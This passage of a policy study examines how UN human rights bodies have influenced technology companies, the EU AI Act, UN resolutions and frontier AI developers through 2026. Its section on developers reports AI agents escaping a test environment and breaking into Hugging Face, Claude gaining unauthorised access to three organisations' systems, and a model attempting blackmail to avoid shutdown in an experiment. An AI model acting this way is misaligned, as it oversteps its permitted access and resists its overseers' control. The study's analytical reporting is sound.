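| Specific findings | Detailed evidence against the army and its commanders | The company and its type of activity | Broad account, mainly from published sources | Leaked documents and 11 inside sources |
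| Named product or customer | Named officers, some of them Facebook users | Depends on the company | Azure; the Israeli army in general | Azure storage; Unit 8200 |
| Press attention | Heavy | Brief, at each update | Considerable | Heavy |
| Staff or investor pressure | Little in public | Little at most companies | Strong among some staff | Strong among some staff |
| Cost of complying | Low | High for many Israeli companies | Very high | Low |
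| What the company did | Banned 20 people and bodies the same day | Most stayed | Repeated its earlier position | Ended some services after seven weeks |
| Grade for the UN finding | Documented influence | Timing only | Timing only | Not applicable |

The two Microsoft columns are the most useful comparison because the company, its customer and the staff unrest were the same in both, but the evidence and the demand differed. The Guardian described a use of Azure that Microsoft's own terms prohibited. Microsoft could check part of the story against its storage records, and could accept the facts without taking a position on genocide. Albanese asked it to accept a disputed legal judgement about genocide and give up the customer entirely.

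The Myanmar mission had the same advantage. Facebook could ban Min Aung Hlaing without accepting any blame for the violence. It needed only a credible reason to treat him as dangerous and a list of names to search for. The company moved more slowly and gave less when the mission criticised Facebook's conduct and asked for data.

Press attention is probably necessary but clearly not sufficient, since journalists also covered Albanese's report and each update of the database. Staff pressure kept the subject under discussion at Microsoft, but Facebook banned the generals with little public pressure from its staff. With so few cases, nobody can say how much each condition matters. The conditions also tend to occur together, because precise allegations attract reporters and give staff something to protest about.

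Cost may matter most in whether a company changes course. Facebook gave up a handful of users in a small market. Microsoft projected in internal documents that Unit 8200 would bring in hundreds of millions of dollars over five years. Even $500 million would be $100 million a year, or about 0.04 per cent of the company's annual revenue of some $280 billion. Microsoft also kept its other Israeli business.

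Courts and legislatures can raise or lower that cost. People sued Airbnb for removing listings, though only about 200 were at stake. In 2022, three years before Albanese wrote to anyone, lawyers at Israel's justice ministry warned of the opposite problem, according to +972 Magazine. They said French and German laws requiring companies to check their supply chains for human rights abuses could lead to orders restricting cloud services to Israel. Those laws make the due diligence described in the Guiding Principles a legal duty.

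## What have UN bodies asked governments to do about AI, and who did it?

Since 2021, UN human rights officials have asked governments to ban AI systems that cannot be used without violating people's rights, and to suspend other dangerous ones until safeguards exist. The European Union's AI Act includes many similar measures, but it contains exceptions that the UN did not want, and the UN had little influence on most of the measures they share. The influence of a UN text on the Act is clearest in what it says about children. The Human Rights Council adopted its first detailed resolution devoted to AI in October 2026. It passed without opposition, but civil society groups found it weak on surveillance.

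### The call for a moratorium

In a September 2021 report on privacy and AI, Michelle Bachelet, Türk's predecessor as High Commissioner, called on governments to ban any AI application that cannot be operated in line with international human rights law. She also called on them to halt the sale and use of AI systems that pose a high risk to people's rights until adequate safeguards are in place.

The ban and the moratorium apply to different kinds of system. A government scheme that scores citizens on their general behaviour and withholds services from those with low scores belongs under the ban, because better testing would not make it acceptable. A program that looks for fraud in benefit claims belongs under the moratorium, because it might be acceptable if officials test it for bias, check its results and let people appeal. The government could then switch it back on.

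Bachelet also asked governments to stop using remote biometric recognition in public places, at least until the authorities could show that it met privacy standards, was accurate enough and did not discriminate. This technology identifies people at a distance, usually by their faces.

Even a facial recognition system with a low error rate can produce mostly false alerts when it scans a crowd. Suppose a camera at a railway station scans 100,000 faces a day and wrongly matches one innocent person in every 1,000 to a police watchlist. It will flag 100 innocent people a day. If five wanted people also pass through that day and the camera catches them all, about 95 per cent of its alerts will be wrong. Better software would reduce the errors but make the privacy problem worse, because a camera that never made a mistake could give the police a complete list of everyone at a demonstration.

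Like Kaye's call on spyware two years earlier, the moratorium left each government to judge its own safeguards.

### What the treaty bodies had already asked for

Three treaty bodies had addressed parts of the subject before Bachelet's report. Their texts carry more legal weight than her recommendations because they interpret binding treaties.

The Human Rights Committee addressed face recognition at protests in July 2020, in its general comment 37 on peaceful assembly. It said that people keep their right to privacy when they gather in public, and that technology that identifies individuals in a crowd may violate that right. It called for independent scrutiny of any decision to collect, share or keep data about peaceful protesters.

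Later that year the Committee on the Elimination of Racial Discrimination addressed algorithmic profiling by the police. One concern was a feedback loop. If software is trained on old arrest records, it will direct more patrols to the districts with the most past arrests. Those patrols will make more arrests there, and the new records will seem to confirm the prediction even if crime is just as common elsewhere. The Committee told states to define such a system's purpose and legal limits before buying it. For face recognition, it suggested a trial under an independent body before any national use.

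The Committee on the Rights of the Child made the most precise demand of the three. In general comment 25, published in March 2021, it told states to prohibit by law the profiling or targeting of children for commercial purposes on the basis of a digital record of their characteristics. A legislator could copy that into a statute almost word for word, whereas "independent scrutiny" leaves open who does the scrutinising and whether they can stop anything.

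### How the Council's wording changed

The Human Rights Council moved more slowly, through a series of resolutions on "new and emerging digital technologies" that began in 2019. After resolution 47/23 in 2021, OHCHR reported on how the Guiding Principles apply to technology companies and on human rights and technical standards. Engineers often follow technical standards more closely than any UN report.

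AI became the main subject in 2023 with the UN Human Rights Council's resolution 53/29, *New and emerging digital technologies and human rights* (2023). Austria, Brazil, Denmark, Morocco, Singapore and South Korea led the negotiations. Global Partners Digital (2023), an advocacy group that gave them informal written comments, describes a move from diagnosis to substance. The resolution's preamble lists face recognition, tracking, profiling, behavioural prediction and the scoring of individuals among the uses that can seriously threaten rights. It adds that "certain applications of artificial intelligence present an unacceptable risk to human rights", but does not name them.

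The resolution's main text covers impact assessments, human oversight, legal responsibility, remedies, the explanation of AI-supported decisions, and checks for bias in training data. A government could base a decent law on these measures, but the Council only "highlights the importance" of them and doesn't call on states to adopt them in any of the nine numbered paragraphs. In the three firmest paragraphs, which begin with "Requests", the Council asks the UN's own human rights office (OHCHR) to map what UN bodies have already recommended on digital technology, expand its capacity to advise states, and keep working on how technology companies should apply the Guiding Principles.

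In June 2025 the High Commissioner told the Human Rights Council that his office could not deliver some of the activities the Council had mandated for 2025 or 2026 because of the UN's cash crisis, according to UN Geneva's *Human Rights Council concludes fifty-ninth regular session* (2025). At the same session, the Council renewed its resolution on digital technology as resolution 59/11, again without a vote (UN Human Rights Council, *New and emerging digital technologies and human rights*, 2025).

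### Buying AI and checking it afterwards

Governments often buy AI as well as regulate it, and setting conditions on a purchase is simpler than passing a law. A city buying a system for its police, for example, can require the seller to hand over test results, accept audits and let the city cancel the contract if the system proves discriminatory.

The Working Group on Business and Human Rights, a body of five independent experts, applied the Guiding Principles to both public and private buyers of AI in its report *Artificial intelligence procurement and deployment* (2025). Its members warned that companies "cannot outsource their human rights responsibilities" by using someone else's AI system, according to ReliefWeb's *Procurement and deployment of artificial intelligence must be aligned with human rights*. They saw governments moving from voluntary guidelines to binding laws, but thought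 the laws had broad exceptions and had given civil society too little say.

The Working Group wanted to prohibit more than Bachelet did. It called for "clear red lines" against systems fundamentally incompatible with human rights, such as remote real-time face recognition, mass surveillance and predictive policing. Bachelet would have let governments resume using face recognition once they had proved it safe, and in 2014 OHCHR had left room for some bulk surveillance with proper safeguards. The Working Group may have concluded by 2025 that governments would never adopt those safeguards. But a government that dislikes the stricter position can still quote the milder one and claim to follow UN advice.

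OHCHR returned to the subject in June 2026 with a study of what states must do from an AI system's design to its retirement. According to the University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *United Nations High Commissioner for Human Rights*, the study recommends that states assess a system's effects repeatedly, consult the people affected, and avoid using AI in areas such as policing, border control, welfare and the armed forces where they cannot effectively reduce the risks. It also recommends that they give oversight bodies enough money and legal power to do their work, and stop companies from using excessive claims of trade secrecy to keep evidence out of court.

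The study's most useful idea is that states should look for harm to groups, as well as harm that accumulates. Suppose a welfare agency's fraud detector wrongly flags 2,400 (3 per cent) of 80,000 claimants from the majority population and 1,200 (6 per cent) of 20,000 from a minority. Each person flagged sees only a delayed payment and a demand for documents, and can't tell that minority claimants face twice the risk. An appeals system that handles one case at a time could therefore run for years without revealing the problem. Finding it requires examining all the results together, and only the agency or a well-equipped regulator has the data to do that.

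Other UN experts also published on AI that month. Irene Khan, the special rapporteur on freedom of expression, warned about the concentration of power among governments and large technology companies, according to *Freedom of Expression in the Digital Sphere* (Dolgoff, 2026). The working group on discrimination against women and girls asked for regulation that accounts for gender, according to *A call for gender responsive regulation in a new digital age* (Mullen, 2026). These requests are compatible, but an official drafting an AI bill would have to read several reports to find out what the UN wants. The mapping exercise the Council ordered in 2023 was supposed to help with this.

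### The resolution of October 2026

Bangladesh and Egypt led the first Council resolution to deal in detail with AI alone. The Council adopted it without a vote on 6 October 2026, as number 63/15. The core group also included Algeria, Austria, Greece, Guyana, Kuwait and Nepal, according to the Bangladeshi outlet bdnews24 (2026), and Bangladesh had presented the text in August. Only Austria had also been in the group that led the 2023 resolution. (The Council had supposedly taken its "first look" at AI that year, too, according to the Manila Bulletin's *UN rights council calls for AI transparency* (2023).)

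Yuval Shany, a law professor, describes the Council's resolution in *Towards a global AI human rights law?*, from the Institute for Ethics in AI. The resolution has a long preamble and 23 operative paragraphs. It affirms that international law applies to the design, development, deployment, use and governance of AI, and calls on states to consider human rights when they write AI rules and to take appropriate measures against harm. This language is firmer than that of 2023 because it addresses states directly. However, the resolution lets each state decide which measures are appropriate and allows for different national contexts and capacities.

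Swissinfo's *UN Human Rights Council in Geneva calls for safeguards on AI* reports stronger demands. It says governments should ban any application that fails to respect human rights, a human must oversee any decision involving AI, and states must clearly define who is responsible. The ban resembles Bachelet's, though almost any government could support it in general terms. Disputes start over whether a particular camera network or border system violates human rights.

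The sponsors' priorities also show in the text. The Egyptian outlet El Balad emphasises the right to development, decent work, cultural and linguistic diversity, and help for developing countries through training and technology transfer on agreed terms. Velez (2026), in *UN Human Rights Council once again navigates troubled waters*, welcomes the insistence that a few actors should not hold all the technical capacity. These are real human rights concerns. A country whose main language barely appears in the training data has good reason to worry about public services that depend on a chatbot, and may worry more about that than about predictive policing software it cannot afford.

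States came to the session with competing proposals for governing AI, according to Arete News' *U.N. rights chief pushes AI ‘red lines’* (2026). The Council adopted at least three texts that touched on the subject, all by consensus. A Chinese resolution on accessibility, presented on behalf of 47 countries, called for innovation, openness and safety in digital technology so that older people and others could use it more easily, according to the Global Times' *Human Rights Council adopts China-proposed resolution on accessibility for all* (2026). Another urged states to protect women and girls from violence that technology makes easier. The accessibility text treats AI mainly as a service people should have access to, the one on women and girls treats digital technology as a source of danger, and resolution 63/15 is meant to do both.

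Civil society groups welcomed 63/15's provisions on economic and social rights and the environment. In ISHR's *HRC63* (2026), they mainly regretted that it does not deal sufficiently with AI-enabled surveillance or with freedom of assembly and association. They also wanted stronger language on the harm to groups that already face discrimination. The criticism is more serious because the 2023 resolution, a general one on digital technology, had already mentioned face recognition and tracking and listed assembly and association among the rights at risk. A resolution devoted to AI should have been able to cover these subjects more fully.

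The sponsors' wish for consensus is a likely reason the text was not stronger. Several governments on the Council use AI to watch their own citizens, and they would have found a paragraph on filming protesters harder to accept than paragraphs on training and access to technology. But the Council, unlike the parties to the weapons convention, can vote, as it did on arms for Israel. The sponsors could have written a stronger text and accepted some opposition. They could not then have claimed that no member objected, and a close vote might have encouraged governments to ignore the result.

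The resolution's immediate effects are inside the UN. The Council will discuss AI in June 2027, and OHCHR will report within a year.

### How much of the UN's advice is in the EU AI Act?

The EU's AI Act of 2024 is the best test of whether governments did what OHCHR asked, because it is binding, detailed and covers most of OHCHR's requests. In November 2023, while negotiators were settling the Act's final text, Türk sent the EU institutions an open letter in which he argued for strict limits on biometric surveillance, a ban on tools that predict whether an individual will commit a crime, and assessments of the effect on people's rights. The table compares the Act with that letter and with Bachelet's 2021 report.

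| Subject | What OHCHR wanted | What the Act provides |
|---|---|---|
| Face recognition in public places | A halt until authorities prove that it is accurate, fair and compatible with privacy | A ban on live use for law enforcement, with exceptions for certain searches, threats and serious crimes; looser rules for searching recorded footage |
| Crime prediction | A ban on tools that make predictions about individuals | A ban only where the prediction rests solely on profiling or personality traits |
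| Impact assessments | Regular assessments by public bodies and businesses | Assessments by public bodies, private providers of public services, and firms that use AI for credit scoring or to price life and health insurance |
| National security | No exemption from the 2021 demands | No coverage of systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes |

If the police wanted to scan the faces of people at a demonstration, Bachelet's moratorium would stop them until they had proved that the system was safe. Under the Act, they may not scan the crowd live just to record who came. They may scan it live for a particular murder suspect if national law allows it and a judge or an independent authority approves, though in an emergency they can start first and request approval within 24 hours. Looser conditions apply if they film the demonstration and search the recording later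 for a suspect. The Act does not apply if the domestic intelligence agency does the scanning purely for national security.

CIVICUS Lens' *AI governance* describes how military and surveillance uses are treated as a significant gap. Part of that gap exists in the EU because its treaties leave national security to the member states. Those states are still bound by the Covenant and the European Convention on Human Rights, so the intelligence agency in the example still has to justify its cameras. But the demonstrator loses the protection of the Act's specific rules and its regulators, and has to rely on much more general law.

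The UN deserves little credit for the parts of the Act that match its advice. The European Commission proposed a ban on live face recognition by the police, with exceptions, in April 2021, five months before Bachelet's report. In June 2023, the European Parliament voted for a stricter ban, a ban on predictive policing and wider impact assessments. Türk's letter came five months after that vote and about a month before the final deal. The Parliament already held the positions he supported and, unlike him, had the power to block the law. It then gave up much of its position on face recognition to governments that wanted exceptions for their police. Türk's letter may have encouraged the Parliament's negotiators, but the evidence for these provisions supports a grade no higher than "timing only".

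Children are the exception, because the preamble of the EU AI Act cites general comment 25 of the Committee on the Rights of the Child in explaining why lawmakers should take children's vulnerability into account. The reference was already in the European Commission's proposal of April 2021, less than two months after the Committee published the comment. The Act also requires developers of high-risk systems to consider whether these are likely to harm people under 18. This influence is documented but modest, since the Act omits the Committee's most precise demand, a ban on profiling children for commercial purposes, and the Commission would probably have mentioned children anyway.

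### The United States accepts the wording

Outside Europe, the United States backed a pledge worded very closely to Bachelet's ban. In March 2024 it sponsored the General Assembly's first resolution on AI, in which states pledged to "refrain from or cease the use" of AI systems that are impossible to operate in compliance with international human rights law (Nover, 2024). The Assembly adopted the resolution without a vote. The pledge is a little weaker than Bachelet's ban, since it covers using such systems but not building or selling them. Her report plausibly contributed to the wording.

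A week later, the White House budget office gave federal agencies until December 2024 to put safeguards in place for AI that affected people's rights or safety, or stop using it. The safeguards included testing, monitoring and, in many cases, a way for people to appeal to a human. The policy was roughly Bachelet's moratorium applied to one government's own systems, but it came from an executive order that President Biden had signed in October 2023. Officials had also published a draft before the Assembly acted, so the policy's only connection with the UN is timing.

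The Trump administration replaced the policy in April 2025. Its version does more to encourage rapid adoption but still requires agencies to stop using "high-impact" AI that does not meet minimum safeguards. Neither version covers national security systems. These rules therefore give an American applying for a disability benefit some of the protection the UN asked for, but none to a foreigner whose messages an intelligence agency sorts with AI.

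The United States has become less willing to discuss these issues at the UN. It is not a member of the Human Rights Council, so the Council did not need its agreement to reach consensus in October 2026. ISHR and other groups say that the United States and Nicaragua persistently refuse to cooperate with the Universal Periodic Review, so other governments cannot easily use the review to press the United States on AI.

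In November 2026 a General Assembly committee approved a draft affirming the UN's role in bringing countries together to discuss non-military AI. The vote was 79 to 57, with 47 abstentions, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). The United States objected, and so did the European Union, which has gone further than almost anyone in regulating AI. The dispute was over how large a part the UN should have in discussing AI rules, so the vote is a poor guide to which governments want them.

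## What have UN bodies asked of frontier AI developers, and how did the developers respond?

In September 2026, Volker Türk asked frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, to strengthen their controls, share information about safety incidents and limit their use of AI in building better AI. He also asked the states where these developers are based, chiefly the United States and China, to make some of these measures mandatory. Several developers endorsed similar ideas that month, but the only evidence connecting their promises with the UN is the timing. The industry influenced Türk more than he influenced it, since its disclosures and warnings supplied much of his evidence.

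### From guidance to warnings

OHCHR began by cooperating with technology companies. Through its B-Tech project, launched in 2019, it tries to work out what the Guiding Principles require of companies that run search engines, phone networks or chatbots. Google, Meta and Microsoft have belonged to a B-Tech group in which companies compare their methods. In 2023 the project turned to generative AI, which produces text, images or code, and grouped the technology's risks under ten existing human rights, including privacy and the rights of the child.

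This approach works well when someone can identify the victim. If a teenager uses an image generator to make a fake nude photo of a classmate, the photo violates her privacy even if no AI law mentions it, and the company can ask what would have prevented it. The approach is less useful for a model that breaks out of a test, because the developer may not know in advance who could be hurt or how.

Membership in the group is poor evidence that B-Tech changed any product, because the companies most likely to join already employ human rights staff.

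In February 2023, Türk called on businesses and governments to develop "effective guardrails" quickly, according to Dawn's *AI poses ‘serious risk’ for human rights, says UN*. In November 2025, he announced a helpdesk to advise governments, companies and civil society on business and human rights, UN News reported. Three months later, he told UN News that people should demand a human rights impact assessment whenever a company designs, releases or markets an AI tool. He compared this to the long testing of a new medicine before it goes on sale.

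The cooperative work continued alongside these warnings. The Global Network Initiative brings together technology companies, NGOs, academics and investors. Its paper *Governing AI Together* lists a session on AI "red lines" that OHCHR organised with two civil society coalitions, and describes a consultation on start-ups in Asia that large technology companies attended. These meetings give OHCHR access to the companies, but the companies can attend without promising anything.

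Allegation letters seem to have played little part so far. UN experts sent none to technology companies between December 2024 and February 2025, and Albanese's complaint about Alphabet concerned cloud computing rather than AI models. Press accounts of Türk's September letter mention no earlier allegation letter to a developer about its models, though this is weak evidence because most such letters get no press coverage. The procedure is also poorly suited to AI developers because victims or their representatives usually start it, and a model that behaves dangerously in a laboratory may not have harmed anyone yet.

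### What Türk asked companies to do

Türk told the Human Rights Council on 7 September that he would write to AI companies "in the coming days". He wanted countries that host AI companies, or take part in their supply chains, to agree on red lines, and he called for independent verification and closer industry cooperation on security, according to UNOG Newsroom's *UN High Commissioner for Human Rights Volker Türk’s Global Update*. Including supply chains brings in countries that make chips or chipmaking machines, even if they have no frontier developer.

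The UN rights chief named no company, but his spokeswoman pointed to the "dangerous agent-training behaviours" in July's Hugging Face incident, according to Citizen Digital's *AI could pose 'existential' risk to humanity, UN rights chief warns* (2026). A large group of OpenAI's agents, which are AI programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Gizmodo reported that Anthropic disclosed the same month that its model Claude had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems.

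The letter followed on 14 September. Türk sent it to countries and AI developers and shared it with the media, according to AFP's *UN calls for ‘urgent action’ to rein in AI*. This was an appeal to a whole industry, so it did not set out allegations against one company and ask for an answer to each. ANI's *At a watershed moment for AI* gives a detailed account of his requests to companies:

- **Controls.** Strengthen existing safeguards across the industry, including automated monitoring of how models behave.
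- **Shared information.** Tell one another which safeguards work and what they have learned from safety incidents.
- **Due diligence.** Carry out human rights due diligence that includes agreed safety standards, and apply those standards across the sector.
- **Monitoring.** Submit to internal independent monitoring, to make the companies more transparent and accountable.
- **Self-improvement.** Limit the use of recursive self-improvement immediately, until research has made it safe.

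Recursive self-improvement means using AI systems to develop more capable ones, which then help to develop the next. Limiting it could set a developer back far more than sharing information would. If a model writes much of a company's code and runs many of its experiments, restricting this work alone would leave the company behind competitors that did not. Türk was sensible to address the whole industry, but his proposal has the same weakness as Kaye's moratorium on spyware. Nobody has the job of deciding when the research is complete, so each company could decide for itself. Outsiders also can't easily see how much of a laboratory's work a model does.

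"Internal independent monitoring" means that monitors work inside a company, where they can see test results and documents that it would never publish. But if the company chooses them, pays them and can end their access, they may hesitate to report something that would delay a profitable model. Facebook's assessment of its role in Myanmar raised a similar problem.

### What he asked host states to do

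Türk called industry self-regulation an urgent first step but "nowhere near sufficient". He therefore asked states that host frontier developers to make human rights due diligence mandatory and require companies to report serious incidents during testing and deployment. He wanted independent, technically competent verification of what AI agents can do, with access to models, documents and test environments. He also wanted an independent body to have the authority to investigate serious incidents immediately, with full access. He opposed giving AI systems legal personality because he wanted identifiable people to remain responsible for what agents do.

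Suppose an AI agent gets onto the internet during a developer's security test and copies patient records from a hospital. The developer has logs showing what instructions the agent received, when staff noticed and whether an earlier test had gone wrong in the same way, while the hospital may know only that someone took its files. Under Türk's proposal, the developer would have to report the incident, investigators could read the logs, and the developer could not blame the agent. Ben Emmerson had asked for something similar on drone strikes.

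Reporting incidents during testing is an important part of the proposal. At a UN meeting on AI governance in July, Türk said that nobody sees safety standards for medicines, cars or aircraft as obstacles to progress, according to UN News. The comparison supports some form of regulation, but the July incidents happened during tests, so pre-sale testing would not have prevented them and a rule limited to products on sale would not have covered them.

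Türk also warned in the letter that whole populations could lose access to drinking water, heating and financial services if AI agents failed, according to the Greek outlet Newsbeast. He presented this as a human rights problem because it would threaten life, food and health. That gives his office a legitimate reason to comment, though it has far more experience with prisons and elections than with software that attacks other software. He asked states to provide the verification he proposed, which would need engineers his office does not have.

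He wanted the main host states to align their rules so that competition did not lead to a "race to the bottom", according to UN News' *Countries must increase AI regulation to avoid ‘existential risks’* (2026). Without aligned rules, a company delayed by strict testing in one country could complain, with some justification, that its foreign rivals did not face the same delay.

### Who was influencing whom?

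Five days after Türk promised to write to the companies, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay that made some similar requests. He proposed outside evaluation of AI models, coordination between companies on the pace of development, and cooperation between governments, and he offered to place outside evaluators inside Anthropic. The dates are evidence about whether Türk prompted any of these proposals.

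| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 18 June | OHCHR publishes its study on AI, which centres on human rights due diligence |
| July | OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face; Anthropic discloses its own incidents |
| 7 September | Türk calls for red lines and independent verification, and promises to write to companies |
| 8 September | Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigns with a warning that AI could kill everyone |
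| 12 September | Amodei publishes *We Must Pace the Frontier* |
| 14 September | Türk sends his letter and welcomes Amodei's proposal |
| 29 September | Six companies sign a voluntary accord with President Trump at the White House |
| 19 November | Türk says there are still no common rules |

Türk's speech came five days before Amodei's essay, so it could have influenced him. But Amodei had more obvious reasons to write, including incidents at his own company and a staff member's resignation four days before the essay. Five days is also a short time to decide on a commitment as intrusive as letting outsiders work inside the company. The grade for the speech is "timing only".

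It is easier to document how AI developers have influenced UN bodies than the reverse. *AI could pose ‘existential’ risk to humanity, UN rights chief warns* (Farge, 2026) quotes Türk as saying in his speech, "I share the concerns of industry insiders". He mentioned models that escaped from secure environments or attempted blackmail. Gizmodo traces the blackmail to an experiment Anthropic published the previous year, which used 16 leading models in simulated companies. In one scenario, Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail a fictional executive who planned to shut it down.

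In Myanmar, UN investigators gathered evidence that Facebook then used. Türk got much of his evidence on frontier AI from the companies, so what he can criticise depends partly on what they choose to reveal. If a developer tests its models less, or publishes less about the results, he has less to quote. This is probably the best argument for making incident reporting compulsory, as he has asked.

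Türk had called for independent verification before Amodei's essay appeared, so he was not simply repeating Amodei's proposals. OHCHR had also made due diligence the centre of its June study, as the University of Padova Human Rights Centre describes. Scientists and campaigners had been calling for red lines for at least a year before Türk joined them. In September 2025, more than 200 public figures, including ten Nobel laureates, asked governments to agree on binding limits and an independent body to enforce them by the end of 2026, according to The Next Web's *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI* (2026).

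Leaders at OpenAI, Google and xAI also expressed agreement with Amodei, UN News reported. He is a competitor, so his restraint or lack of it directly affects their own options. President Trump and other Republicans opposed him, and the *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, dismissed his essay as an attempt to preserve America's technological lead, according to Newsbeast. The newspaper's reaction suggests one advantage of a request from a UN official. Beijing would find it harder to dismiss Türk's proposal as a business tactic, because he has no shares in an American AI company.

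The White House accord came two weeks after Türk's letter. Its provisions on internal controls and outside auditors overlap with his requests to companies. But the accord is voluntary, whereas he had asked host states to impose legal duties, and it gives affected people no remedy. Only the timing connects it with the UN, and Trump is unlikely to have followed the High Commissioner's lead on this subject. In November Trump said from Shenzhen that he wanted no global regulation of AI, according to Key4biz's *ONU* (2026).

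On 19 November Türk told a conference in Geneva that he had written to the frontier companies and that there were still "no common rules to pace or steer AI development". The Straits Times' *AI being run in a ‘mediaeval’ way* reports his speech but mentions no reply from them. Companies may have answered privately, and an open letter to a whole industry creates less pressure to reply than questions addressed to one firm.

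### Human rights policies and safety frameworks

Frontier developers tend to keep their human rights commitments separate from their rules for deciding whether a model is too dangerous to release. Google, Microsoft and Meta all refer to the Guiding Principles in their human rights policies. The rules about dangerous models appear in documents usually called safety frameworks, which rely on tests of what a model can do. OpenAI's April 2025 framework shows how different the two approaches are.

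| Question | Human rights due diligence | OpenAI's 2025 safety framework |
|---|---|---|
| What is a severe harm? | One that is grave, affects many people or is hard to reverse | Death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage |
| What should prompt action? | An actual or possible harm to someone's rights | A model reaching a set level of ability in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement |
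| Whose knowledge counts? | People who may be harmed, and human rights experts | Mostly technical and security experts |
| What should the company do? | Prevent or reduce the harm, and help to remedy harm it caused or contributed to | Add safeguards before release or, at the highest level, during development |

A welfare agency's fraud detector that wrongly accuses 3,600 people would fall far below OpenAI's threshold for severe harm. Due diligence should catch this harm, because losing a benefit can mean losing a home and because the company is supposed to ask claimants what happens to them. But consulting affected people helps little in deciding whether a model could teach someone to make a dangerous virus, because the victims could be anyone and would know less about the danger than a biologist running a careful test.

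Under Türk's request for due diligence that includes agreed safety standards, a company would both test for catastrophic abilities and assess who might lose a job, a benefit or their privacy. His proposal does not specify who would agree the standards. If developers write them alone, the standards may closely resemble their existing frameworks.

A company can also drop a specific limit while keeping a general commitment to human rights. In February 2025 Google dropped its promise not to develop AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violates international norms. Its revised principles still referred to international law and human rights. An engineer could have applied the old promise to a particular contract, but the new wording leaves much more room to argue about whether a contract is acceptable.

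In 2023 Anthropic published a list of principles for training Claude, some of which it based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, adopted by the General Assembly in 1948. This was an unusually direct use of a UN text. During training, a model compares two possible answers and chooses the one that better fits a principle, such as supporting freedom and equality. Developers then train the model on many such choices so that it becomes more likely to give the preferred kind of answer. In November 2026 Türk suggested that companies give the Declaration "as the task to AI" during training.

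This is a documented case of a UN text influencing a frontier model, and most UN reports on AI have no such documented influence. But the Declaration was written for governments, and Anthropic chose which parts to use and how to phrase them. Training of this kind also affects how a model tends to behave but doesn't guarantee it. Claude still gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems in 2026. Nor can the principles in its training data settle whether Anthropic should sell it to a particular army.

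### Amnesty's letters about military use

On 5 May 2026, Amnesty International wrote to OpenAI and Anthropic to ask about the human rights risks of using their technology for military purposes (Amnesty International, *Global*, 2026). The letters had no UN status because Amnesty is an NGO, but they worked much like allegation letters. OpenAI answered within a week, and Anthropic had not replied when Amnesty published OpenAI's answer.

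OpenAI (2026) listed three red lines in its agreement with the Pentagon: no use of its technology for mass domestic surveillance, for directing autonomous weapons, or for high-stakes automated decisions. It added that it does not rely on the contract alone, because the agreement also provides for technical safeguards and oversight by OpenAI staff. It also said that human rights are among the principles that shape its models' behaviour.

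The limits resemble what UN bodies have asked for, but they leave gaps:

- **Surveillance abroad.** The red line covers "domestic" surveillance. It would not protect the foreigners abroad whom the Human Rights Committee also wants covered.
- **Help with targeting.** An AI system that recommends targets to an officer does not itself direct an autonomous weapon. If the officer approves each recommendation after a few seconds, the red line on weapons may not apply, even though the officer has exercised little judgement. The rule on high-stakes decisions might, depending on how much human review it requires.
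- **Breaches.** OpenAI wrote that if it found a breach, it would work with the Pentagon to fix it. It did not say when it would end the contract, which the Guiding Principles expect a company to consider if it cannot stop a customer's abuse.

OpenAI did not mention the Guiding Principles or due diligence in its reply. It said it "will" provide several safeguards, which Amnesty had no way to check. The reply is still useful because Amnesty and others can hold OpenAI to three specific promises. If a later report said the Pentagon had used OpenAI's models to direct an autonomous weapon, the company would find it hard to justify.

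Anthropic's failure to answer Amnesty is difficult to interpret because the company was in a legal dispute with the US government over two of the same subjects, and lawyers often advise clients in such disputes to say little. Its conduct in the dispute is better evidence of its position.

### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

Earlier in 2026, Anthropic was the only major AI company working with the Pentagon on classified systems, according to Gizmodo. Officials wanted a contract that let them use its technology for "any lawful purpose". Anthropic disagreed, mainly over domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, and the talks failed.

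Restricting AI to lawful uses leaves out much of what the UN bodies have asked for. US rules do not prohibit autonomous weapons or the surveillance of foreigners that the Human Rights Committee has criticised. A company that agreed to any lawful use would leave these decisions to the government, although its responsibilities under the Guiding Principles can go beyond national law.

The Trump administration then declared Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label it normally applies to foreign companies it considers a threat to national security. Anthropic filed two lawsuits. In August a federal judge ruled in one of them that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company, violating its right to free speech, and had denied it due process. The other was still before an appeals court in Washington in early September. Shortly before then, a Pentagon official wrote that Anthropic was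 still a designated risk, despite the August ruling.

A company can therefore adopt limits that UN bodies favour, and accept serious consequences for doing so, without the UN having persuaded it. Gizmodo's account describes no UN role in the dispute, and the judge relied on the US Constitution. Anthropic's refusal does not qualify even as "timing only" evidence of UN influence, because no particular UN finding prompted a change in its position.

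Limits that a company adopts for its own reasons may be narrower than those the UN wants, and may not last as long. A developer could refuse to let its model control weapons because the model makes too many mistakes, because its engineers would resign, or because it agrees with Heyns that a machine should not decide whom to kill. All three reasons lead to the same contract today, but if the next model makes fewer mistakes than a soldier, the first reason will no longer apply, while Heyns's argument still will. Knowing the company's reason would therefore help a military customer predict whether the refusal will last.

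The Pentagon had resisted Anthropic's limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, yet OpenAI says its own agreement includes limits on both. OpenAI's wording may give the government more freedom, or officials may have objected more to Anthropic demanding limits than to the limits themselves. Either way, the Pentagon could get a frontier model without settling with Anthropic.

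## Why is the hold on frontier AI developers weak, and what would strengthen it?

UN human rights bodies have little influence over frontier AI developers, mainly because the United States and China, home to most of those companies, can refuse to cooperate with few consequences. A binding treaty, more funding, technical inspections and clearer rules would all help, but most of these depend on the same two governments. Measures that bypass them, such as European law or a precise request to one company, are more realistic but would achieve less.

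### Companies have no binding duty

Much of what Volker Türk asked of the developers in September 2026 rests on the Guiding Principles, which a company can ignore without breaking any law. In November he opened a UN forum on business in Geneva by calling for a legally binding instrument. ABC Color's *Alto comisionado de la ONU reclama que se obligue a empresas* (2026) reports that he cited figures from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, showing that about 70 per cent of large companies publicly commit to responsible conduct but only about 10 per cent commit to providing a remedy if they harm people's rights. Committing to remedy is potentially much more expensive, because a company may one day have to pay a great deal to fulfil it.

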